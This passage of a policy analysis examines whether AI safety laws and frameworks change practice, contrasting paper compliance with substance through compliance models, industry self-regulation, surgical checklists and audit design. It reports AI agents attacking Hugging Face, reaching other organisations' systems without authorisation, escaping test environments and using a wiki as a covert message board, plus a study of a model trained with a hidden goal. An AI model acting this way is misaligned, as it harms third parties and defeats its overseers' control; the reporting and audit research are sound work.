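Possible fines give a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, but Anthropic cited competition when it explained its revision, and nothing public suggests that it acted because of SB 53. The EU limits revisions more than California does, because a provider there may revise its framework but must still reduce systemic risk to the Commission's satisfaction.

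### Which failures a developer must report

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets.

The July attack at Hugging Face may not have been a reportable incident in California. SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" in four ways. Two require death or bodily injury, from a loss of control or from unauthorised access to a model. Another requires a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage, and nobody has reported anything like that at Hugging Face. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke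 such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the attack met all of those conditions.

OpenAI reported the attack to the EU but, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, didn't report another incident, in which its agents targeted the software registry RubyGems in May. Independent security researchers made that incident public in September. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. The AI Act requires providers to report "serious" incidents but doesn't make clear how serious they have to be, and Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the word narrowly.

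Journalists disagree about whether OpenAI reported a further case, in which its agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. Euractiv lists it among the incidents that OpenAI did not report, but Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, writes that the Commission confirmed to Reuters that it had received a report. The Act requires reporting without undue delay, but the Commission would not say when the report arrived. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take.

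Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack but may not cover future incidents. The developer is the first to judge whether an incident meets the legal test, and it has little to gain from deciding that a doubtful case qualifies.

### What the Commission has asked

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevented people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The Commission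 left out some providers it had been in close contact with.

OpenAI and Anthropic later received requests, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), citing the same report, says both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient. The requests concern the Hugging Face attack and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

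The office read what the companies had sent and asked for more, which goes beyond checking that the documents exist. A company risks a fine if it ignores a formal request or gives a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. Still, a request produces more documents that the company writes about itself. The Commission can also demand access to a model and test it, which can reveal what the model does even if its developer's description is mistaken. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

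In extreme cases the Commission can restrict or recall a model. Before ordering any measure, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments, and the Commission can make these binding. The company would again be drafting its own rule, but the Commission could refuse the draft and object to later changes.

Enforcement could still fail because of the Act's scope. Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers told reporters that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the EU can regulate a model once it is on the market but has little authority over the period when developers run it without the usual protections. SB 53 avoids this problem, at least on paper, by requiring large developers to describe how they manage the risks of using their models internally.

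### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The state could still base an argument on SB 53, the newer law, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a breach of another statute can count.

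OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight. The attorney general's complaint alleges that the company broke its own internal policies, missed signs that its agents were misusing other organisations' resources, and learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. If a court agrees, one of the developers that had done most to write such policies will have failed to follow its own.

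OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, or about a third, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. The complaint's opening doesn't define a loss of control, and the 80 may include events that caused no harm. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish their incidents, so the gap is more relevant to the claim that OpenAI misled people, since a reader who knew of 27 cases would have been less concerned about its control over its models than one who knew of 80.

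In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, Barmann (2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, as saying the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri also said the company takes misalignment seriously and has engaged constructively with the attorney general. But according to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has yet decided who is right. If other developers have the same problem, that would not excuse misleading statements, but it might help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable for the industry.

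The attorney general wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. Courts can also count violations by the number of people misled, which could produce a far larger sum. The suit also seeks an order to stop the alleged practices, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests models. SB 53 provides only a fine for a developer that breaks its framework.

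Other plaintiffs are also using general law. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' warnings about catastrophic risk as evidence that they know they cannot control their models. Critics can thus make use of public commitments and warnings, as the defenders of aspirational talk would hope, but this also gives companies a reason to say less. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that 15 states have jointly demanded more information from OpenAI about the July attack.

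### How companies kept earlier promises

Before these laws, developers had made similar commitments voluntarily. In 2023, leading AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing models before release, investing in security and reporting their systems' limits. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

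These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would also have received zero. A company can also report its commitments well and still lose control of its agents. OpenAI had the best score about a year before its agents attacked Hugging Face. That one case doesn't make the ranking worthless, especially since the ranking covered many subjects besides the containment of experimental models.

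In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall without new science. For example, few stated how much risk they would accept or which capability would make them stop development.

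The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, also grades companies' wider safety practices. In its December 2025 index, the highest grade was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Such grades can embarrass a company into publishing more. But they depend mostly on public documents and the companies' own answers, so a developer could raise its score by writing better documents without changing its practices.

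### Releases that changed

Some releases did change because of a framework. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It therefore applied the stricter protections in its policy, including filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security for the model weights. OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed safeguards even though it had no definitive test for autonomy.

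OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and added safeguards without definitive proof that the model had reached that level. The same month, it postponed the release of a model that anyone could download, to allow more time for safety tests. Staff then trained the model for misuse to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. They concluded that it stayed below the threshold for high capability, and OpenAI released it in August. The testing was more than a formality, because it delayed the release.

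All three decisions came before SB 53 took effect, so they can't be attributed to the law, but they show that staff sometimes treated the frameworks as real constraints. Commercial motives may have favored the same decisions, since a company that sells to banks and governments does not want its model associated with a weapon.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it was setting up more isolated testing environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring. In September it announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster and disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour by its models. These measures address the failures the attack exposed, so they look more substantial than a rewritten policy. But they followed a public attack on another company. To judge whether they work, outsiders would need to know how quickly OpenAI's staff now notice an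 agent that has left its test environment.

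## When a mandate changes practice

A firm that comes under a new duty can ignore it, write the required documents and carry on as before, or change how it works. Its choice depends partly on how often inspectors come and partly on whether they can tell if the firm does what its documents say. Inspections achieve little if they almost never happen or if a good policy document satisfies every inspector.

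### Three choices and their expected costs

A simple model makes this precise. Call the firm's choices nothing, paper and substance. Paper costs the firm P. Substance costs S but also brings the firm a benefit of its own, B, such as fewer complaints. An authority inspects the firm in a given year with probability q and fines it F if it finds a breach. Inspectors always catch a firm that has done nothing, because it has no documents to show. They see through paper with probability d, and they never fine a firm that has chosen substance. The firm's expected costs for the year are:

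- nothing: qF
- paper: P + qdF
- substance: S − B

A firm that only minimises its costs chooses substance when it is cheaper than both paper and doing nothing. Substance is cheaper than paper when S − P < qdF + B, meaning that the extra cost of real change is less than the expected fine for faking it plus the benefit of the change. Substance is cheaper than doing nothing when S < qF + B.

These figures are invented. Suppose a course and a policy would cost the insurer €20,000 (P), while giving its claims handlers time to check files properly would cost €200,000 (S). Proper checks would save it €50,000 (B) in complaints and lawsuits, and the fine is €1 million (F).

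| Chance of inspection (q) | Chance of seeing through paper (d) | Nothing | Paper | Substance | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | €50,000 | €25,000 | €150,000 | Paper |
| 20% | 10% | €200,000 | €40,000 | €150,000 | Paper |
| 5% | 90% | €50,000 | €65,000 | €150,000 | Nothing |
| 20% | 90% | €200,000 | €200,000 | €150,000 | Substance |

If inspectors detect paper compliance only 10% of the time, quadrupling inspections doesn't change the insurer's choice. Even annual inspections wouldn't, because paper compliance would then cost €120,000, still less than substantive compliance. If the authority instead trains its inspectors but keeps visiting 5% of firms, the insurer stops producing the documents. Officially recorded open non-compliance would rise, but customers would be no worse off because the documents had never protected them.

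A higher fine can compensate for weak inspections. When the chance of an inspection and the chance that inspectors detect paper-only compliance are both at their lowest, the fine must exceed €26 million before real compliance becomes the cheapest choice. If inspectors detect paper-only compliance 90% of the time, a fine of just over €3 million is enough, even if they visit only one firm in twenty.

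Cheaper documents also make paper more likely. If a language model cuts the cost of paper to €1,000, the insurer in the third row switches from doing nothing to producing paper, at a total cost of €46,000. Benefits to the firm itself make substance more likely. If proper checks saved the insurer more than €175,000, it would choose substance even in the first row. The start-up whose developers installed a monitoring tool also stood to benefit, because they already wanted to trace customers' errors.

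The model leaves out professional norms. Investment advisers who had studied more ethics for their exam committed less misconduct than colleagues at the same branch, who faced about the same risk of a penalty. The model also leaves out capacity. A firm that can't hire anyone qualified to test its system can't comply in substance, however much it is willing to spend, and a fine leaves it with less money for testing.

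Uncertainty about what works is a harder problem. The model assumes that €200,000 buys better decisions. If handlers open the files but automation bias still leads them to accept the system's output, an inspector who checks only that the files were opened will approve a means–ends gap. Inspectors can also make the opposite mistake and fine a firm that has changed its practice. If they fined one such firm in four, substance would lose its whole advantage in the last row.

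### Promises to self-police

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. A company can therefore gain by promising to police itself, even if it doesn't keep the promise. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when such promises led to better compliance at industrial facilities covered by the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, which fits the model.

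Short and Toffel also found that facilities were more likely to keep the promise if they made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. This fits the model less well, because in the model a threat can only help. They suggest that threats may weaken people's own wish to do the right thing. Facilities under threat may also have already been in trouble and promised whatever would get them out of it. Facilities with a poor compliance history were significantly less likely to follow through, which gives this second explanation some support. That result also casts doubt on the hope that self-policing will reform the worst firms, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-policing can't replace ordinary enforcement.

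Surveillance also has to be able to detect the behaviour it targets. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* compares state and federal pollution prevention programmes and finds that fees and non-reporting penalties changed releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. An earlier working paper, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, points out that better monitoring can raise or lower reported pollution, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A plant that used to understate its releases might correct its figures when it expects a check, so its pollution would seem to rise because its reports had become more accurate.

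### A chemical industry programme without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole chemical industry's reputation suffered, with favourable views of it in the United States falling from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It consisted of ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

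The codes specified what companies had to organise but not how much they had to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", for example, but each company set its own target and could meet the requirement by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association did not require outside verification of the reports, and it had never expelled a member for poor implementation.

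In the model, F and d are both close to zero here, so a company chooses substance only if its own benefit covers the extra cost. The main benefit was a better reputation, but a company that cleaned up its plants paid the full cost and shared that benefit with every other chemical company. Membership alone also made a company look responsible, a benefit of paper compliance that the model doesn't include.

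King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996 to find out whether members cut their pollution faster. The study used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants report their releases of toxic chemicals. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. It then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

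Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and afterwards their relative performance improved more slowly than that of non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. The study is good evidence that the programme didn't speed up its members' progress and much weaker evidence that it slowed them down. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The codes also covered matters, such as emergency planning, that emissions data don't measure.

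The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. Both can make real reductions worthwhile without a fine. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that critics may have turned their attention to companies outside the programme. If so, membership partly shielded companies from the pressure on everyone else.

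The American nuclear industry also regulates itself, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but with a government regulator behind it. King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The threat of a shutdown was probably not the only reason for this success, since the industry had fewer companies and less competition.

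The chemical industry later replaced its old codes with a management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and need clear, impartial checks on compliance. AI developers that write their own safety frameworks likewise set their own targets, although California can fine them for falling short.

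### Plans that the law required

In the 1990s, 14 American states passed laws for manufacturers that resembled the pollution code. A plant had to track its use of certain toxic chemicals, review its production and set its own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. The laws specified neither the technology nor the size of the reduction. Lawyers call this management-based regulation. It avoids the danger Wijen described, that a uniform rule will suit some sites badly, but it also makes it easy for a reluctant firm to write a plan and never carry it out.

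Yet the plans seem to have made a difference. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without such laws. Plants under the planning laws reduced their total toxic releases more and were more likely to change their production to create less waste. Bennear compared changes in releases, which avoids crediting the laws for the lower releases those states already had before the laws took effect.

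Some of the measured decline may come from the reporting rules. A plant has to report a chemical only if it handles more than a certain amount in a year, such as 10,000 pounds. If it cuts its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,500, its releases disappear from the data, although it may still be releasing nearly as much. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller), from the same research project as Bennear's study, estimates that this could account for up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. Plants in states without planning laws could also drop below a federal threshold, so this doesn't invalidate Bennear's result, but it makes the size of the benefit uncertain.

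One likely reason a compulsory plan would work when the voluntary codes apparently didn't is that the law required firms to examine their processes, even though it required nothing more. In the model, a firm already knows its own benefit, but a plant that has never tracked its solvents doesn't know how much money it is wasting. Suppose a firm thinks a cleaner process would save it €50,000, then discovers while writing its plan that the saving is €190,000. With the invented figures used above, substantive compliance now costs only €10,000 a year, less than paper compliance, even if inspectors rarely come.

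Stavins and Miller write that planning requirements are likely to be cheaper than other rules when the regulated firms differ widely, the risk is hard to measure and uncertain in extent, and a conventional rule would require the regulator to know a great deal. This is a fair description of AI. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, therefore argue that governments should require AI companies to keep identifying, monitoring and reducing their own risks, instead of setting technical rules in advance. For instance, a company that has to look for discrimination might find kinds that a ban on using race as an input would miss.

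Coglianese and Crum support their case with Bennear's study and with research that found less foodborne illness after food companies had to plan for hazards. They also suggest that an outside review of a company's safety plan might have led to more night-time testing before a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. This is speculation about a single accident, and they say that good results are "never guaranteed". They want stricter requirements for systems that have already caused problems, including more frequent monitoring and possibly the regulator's approval of the plan. Short and Toffel's finding about poor compliers supports these stricter requirements.

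A planning duty can reveal B but can't make it positive, so the comparison with pollution fails if the firm has nothing to gain from what it discovers. Wasted chemicals cost a factory money, but a wrongly refused claim saves an insurer money unless the customer complains. If the insurer's review showed that its system refused 60 valid claims in every 1,000, the finance department might prefer to leave the system as it is.

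### A surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

Hospitals provide a direct comparison between a practice that staff adopted with support and the same practice under a mandate. The practice is the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical safety checklist. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation before cutting, and a nurse counts the sponges before the patient leaves the room.

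*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. It compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and complications from 11% to 7%. Practice also changed. The share of patients who received all six tracked safety steps rose from 34% to 57%. The study had no control group, and the staff knew researchers were watching them, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

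In 2010 Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before and after 101 hospitals adopted one, covering more than 200,000 operations. The hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant.

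The surgeon and patient safety researcher Lucian Leape argued in an accompanying editorial that the most likely explanation was that many teams had not used the checklist. Someone can tick 19 boxes in a few seconds without the team talking to each other. In the model, the hospitals had good reason to complete the paperwork without changing practice, since reporting full use made them look safe and nobody routinely observed operations to check. If Leape is right, Ontario had a gap between policy and practice that did not show in its compliance figures.

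The checklist may also have helped less in Ontario because patients there were already less likely to die, or three months may have been too short for teams to learn to use it well. The results are compatible with a moderate benefit, a fall of up to about a fifth in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving seen in the eight hospitals. If teams did use the checklist properly and it made no difference, Ontario had a means–ends gap instead. The study can't show whether teams used it properly because it relied on hospitals' reports of use.

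Later research has had mixed results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study in which staff received team training, monitoring and coaching along with the checklist. Infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but infections did not change significantly for the other six kinds of surgery, and overall mortality did not improve. Making seven comparisons raises the odds that at least one will show an improvement by chance, so the bowel surgery result is weaker evidence than it looks.

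Scotland had better results nationally after it introduced the checklist as part of a wider patient safety programme. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a study in which surgical deaths were 36.6% lower in relative terms afterwards. Patients who didn't have surgery showed no similar trend, which makes a general improvement in Scottish hospitals a less likely explanation. The study can't separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the programme, but the combination may be the practical lesson, because support makes it easier to do the work properly, while a reporting duty alone only increases the demand for reports.

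In *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist*, a survey of facilities in Ethiopia, 17% of those that used the checklist recorded deaths around surgery, compared with 43% of those that didn't. But only 30 facilities didn't use it, and a hospital with enough nurses to run a checklist probably provides safer surgery in other ways too.

### When the seller controls the evidence

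The insurer bought its claims system from a supplier, which decides how much of the system outsiders can see and how much to spend on preventing wrongly refused claims. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) model this situation with an AI vendor, a deployer and a regulator. They call it "proxy compliance" when the vendor provides just enough documentation to sell its product and reduces harm by less than would be best for society. The term covers vendors who do some real safety work but too little, so it is broader than the "paper" choice in the three-choice model.

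The game proceeds in three steps:

1. The vendor chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much to spend on reducing harm. Buyers insist on a minimum of auditability, such as documentation and standard test results.
2. If the system meets the minimum, the deployer buys it and decides how closely to monitor it. Monitoring costs money and pays only if finding a fault gives the deployer some leverage, such as a credible threat to leave.
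3. The system may then cause harm. The regulator needs evidence to punish the vendor, and it is more likely to get that evidence if the system is auditable and the deployer has been monitoring it.

The vendor makes the system only as auditable as the rules require, because anything more would cost money and make a penalty more likely. Its spending on safety depends on the penalty it expects. Once the insurer has connected the system to its archive and trained its staff to use it, changing suppliers becomes expensive, so the insurer's complaints about errors put less pressure on the vendor. The insurer therefore monitors less, which leaves the regulator with less evidence and the vendor with less reason to prevent errors, while the documentation looks the same.

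Burnat and Davidson illustrate this with invented values in which a system has a 60% chance of causing harm if the vendor does nothing to prevent it. When changing suppliers is very expensive and there are no independent audits, the vendor's efforts reduce the risk to 37%. Making it easier to switch reduces it to 27%, and adding strong independent audits as well reduces it to zero. The same equations imply that audits less than half as strong would also eliminate the risk, even if switching remained very expensive.

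In the three-choice model, inspectors have a fixed chance of detecting compliance that exists only on paper. Here the regulated company partly controls that chance because it decides what inspectors can see. An authority that only inspects more often could end up reading more of the vendor's own documents. An insurer that can switch vendors has a reason to look for errors, so the model also explains why a regulator might care whether customers can take their data and settings to a competitor, even though this looks like a question for competition law.

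Mandatory incident reports and liability for harm can also make the vendor spend more on safety. Incident reports give the regulator evidence from another source, but they add little if the duty to report covers few incidents or companies ignore it. Liability tied directly to the harm doesn't depend on how auditable the system is. Burnat and Davidson note that EU law provides only part of this. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software and doesn't require proof of fault, but the victim must still show a defect, damage and a causal link between them. In October 2025, the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made evidence easier to obtain.

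The model assumes that everyone knows how risky the system is and that the deployer can observe how much the vendor has done to reduce harm before deciding how closely to monitor it. A real insurer rarely knows either. In the example with strong audits, the deployer stops monitoring altogether because no risk remains, but an insurer that did this could miss errors introduced by the next software update. The model also includes only one vendor, so it can't show whether competition for a good reputation would improve outcomes.

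Burnat and Davidson present their results as hypotheses to test, not as estimates of any policy's effects. They predict, for example, that when regulators or outside researchers gain independent access, vendors will spend more on reducing harm and the gap between the performance vendors report and what outsiders measure will narrow. Researchers could test this by comparing similar systems before and after such access begins. The prediction depends on the audits being independent. Burnat and Davidson warn that auditors and the companies they audit can share an interest in looking rigorous, and an audit of that kind puts little more pressure on the vendor than its own paperwork did.

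## What an audit must examine to see the gap

Whether an inspector detects paper compliance depends largely on the evidence she collects. She needs evidence of how people work to find a policy–practice gap, and also of what their work achieves to find a means–ends gap.

### Six kinds of evidence

The table runs roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | What the auditor collects | What it can reveal | What it misses | How a firm can prepare |
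|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Policies, completion records, organisational charts | Open non-compliance | Whether anyone follows them | Write or buy them before the visit |
| Interviews | Staff's accounts of how they work | A policy–practice gap, if people speak freely | Habits they don't notice or fear to admit | Choose and coach the interviewees |
| Work records | Logs, emails and dated files that the work itself produces | A policy–practice gap | Whether a step did any good | Have staff take the logged step without the thought behind it |
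| Direct observation | Notes on people at work | A policy–practice gap and some useless steps | How people behave when nobody is watching | Put the best staff on that shift |
| Planted tests | Responses to errors the auditor has inserted | Either gap, when combined with work records | Errors unlike the planted ones | Warn staff, or teach them to recognise a plant |
| Measured results | Outcomes, such as wrongful refusals found in a full second review | That something is wrong | Which gap it is, and what caused a change | Pick a flattering measure or period |

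Interviews are more useful than their place in the table suggests, because they are quick and help the auditor decide where to look. A junior claims handler can explain in two minutes, without her manager present, that nobody opens the original file on a busy day. The auditor should choose the interviewees from the payroll herself.

Observation can mislead an audit because people may behave differently when they are watched. In a Canadian hospital, Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues found in 2014 that staff used hand sanitiser about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. An observer in Ontario's operating theatres could still have determined whether teams were skipping the surgical checklist, as Leape suspected, if she had stayed long enough for them to forget about her.

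### Auditing the insurer

Suppose an auditor visits the insurer and starts with the training log. She checks 30 of the 490 completion records against payroll and the course provider's data. All 30 are genuine, and the policy on opening files is clear and properly approved. If she stops here, she will truthfully report that she found no problems.

She then asks for the claims software's log. Over three months, handlers opened the original file before only 35% of refusals, so the insurer has a policy–practice gap. She can't tell from the log whether opening the file helps.

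To find that out, she plants errors. She takes old claims that two senior handlers independently judged valid, changes the names and dates, and sets the AI's recommendation to "refuse". Then she puts them in the ordinary queue. Airports do something similar with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener notices.

How many claims should she plant? If handlers would fail on a share *g* of such cases, the chance that they pass any one of them is 1 − *g*, and the chance that they pass all *n* is (1 − *g*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore:

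1 − (1 − *g*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *g* at 10%, 22 cases give about a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. With *g* at 1%, she would need 230 for the same chance. The formula assumes that the cases are independent, so giving all 22 to one handler would mostly test that handler. A firm that fails 10% of the time would still pass a 22-case test about one time in ten, so a clean result doesn't rule out that failure rate.

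Planting errors takes much less work than looking for real ones. With 45 wrongful refusals issued per 1,000 claims, the auditor would have to reassess about 50 ordinary claims from scratch for a 90% chance of finding at least one.

One failure shows only that failures happen. To estimate how often, she plants 40 claims over a month, spread across the handlers, and checks the log to see who opened the file. (These results are as invented as the insurer.)

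| | Accepted the wrong refusal | Rejected it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the file | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Did not open it | 22 | 4 | 26 |
| All planted claims | 30 | 10 | 40 |

Handlers accepted 75% of the wrong recommendations, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. They ignored the policy in 22 of the 30 failures. In the other eight, they followed it and still accepted the wrong recommendation, as the trained physicians in the automation bias trial sometimes did.

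The table also gives a rough idea of what stricter supervision could achieve. If every handler opened every file and did as well as those who already open them, handlers would still accept 57% of the wrong recommendations, and wrongful refusals would fall from 45 to about 34 per 1,000 claims. This estimate rests on only 14 cases and is probably optimistic, since the people who open files now may be the more careful ones. Even so, it is a reason for the insurer not to spend its whole budget on making people open files.

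How hard the planted errors are to spot also affects the result, as it did with San Diego's fake phishing emails. An auditor who plants only absurd refusals will make the handlers look excellent, so she should copy mistakes the system has made.

### Whether the course deserves the credit

Now suppose the insurer buys a better course and the acceptance rate falls from 75% to 55%. The course may not have caused the whole 20-point drop, because over the same months the busy season may have ended, or the supplier may have started to show the reasons for each recommendation.

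The insurer can find out by staggering the course. It randomly assigns half the handlers to take it in March and half in July, then plants errors in both groups' claims in May. If the untrained half has also improved, from 75% to 58%, the course accounts for about three points. With 200 planted claims in each group, the margin of error on that difference is around ten points, so the difference could be due to chance.

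Everyone eventually gets the training, so the delay is easy to defend, though less so if the insurer already has good evidence that the course prevents serious harm. Trained handlers may pass on what they have learned to colleagues who are still waiting for the course, which would hide some of its benefit. Assigning whole teams instead of individuals reduces this problem, but the insurer then needs more teams to get a clear answer.

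### Testing people who don't know

A planted test deceives people at work. Using fictional claims protects customers, as long as someone stops the resulting refusal letters and payments from going out. The test also takes little time, since 40 claims at ten minutes each take less than seven hours. Its effect on the handlers is harder to justify, because they haven't agreed to this particular test and may fear for their jobs.

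To make the tests fair, the employer would tell all staff that planted cases are used during the year, without saying when, and agree the rules with staff representatives beforehand. In Germany, a works council generally has to agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff. The auditor should report results by team and explain the planted cases afterwards. General notice may make handlers a little more careful all year, which slightly inflates the results but doesn't harm customers.

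If the report leaves out names, a manager can't coach the one handler who accepts everything. The danger may justify scoring airport screeners individually. At the insurer, though, discipline would often fall on the wrong person, because managers set the daily target that leaves handlers too little time to open every file.

### Tracing one release

A similar audit of an AI developer could begin with a single release and work backwards. In a hypothetical case, a developer's framework promises to test the final version of each model for hacking ability and to add safeguards if the result is high. The developer released a model on 20 May.

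The auditor first gets the settings from launch day to see which safeguards were running. The auditor then examines the release decision, which executives made on 12 May after reading a memo that rated the cyber risk as moderate. The test files show that the tests ran from 2 to 9 May, but the training log shows that engineers kept training the model until 15 May. The company therefore tested a different version from the one it released, a gap between policy and practice that its published report would not reveal.

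She then looks for disagreement. In a message from 10 May, a tester complained that the model had only two hours for each hacking task and might have succeeded with more time. The memo left this out. If the tester was right, there is also a means–ends gap, because the company could have run the promised test on the correct version and still missed the danger. She would also question a file with no dissent, since experts rarely all agree about a borderline result.

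The auditor needs the framework as it stood on 12 May and the memo's edit history, because a company can write a convincing justification after the event. A developer that expects an audit can discuss doubts by phone or move them into correspondence with its lawyers, which it may then refuse to hand over. Interviews can recover some of these discussions. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, asked the company to answer an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading, although they were still the company's own account.

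Planted tests also work here. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it, and three did. A developer whose safety team regularly missed planted problems would have little reason to trust that team when it finds nothing wrong.

### What METR learned from more records

The investigation that followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much an audit depends on who selects the records. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They describe the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

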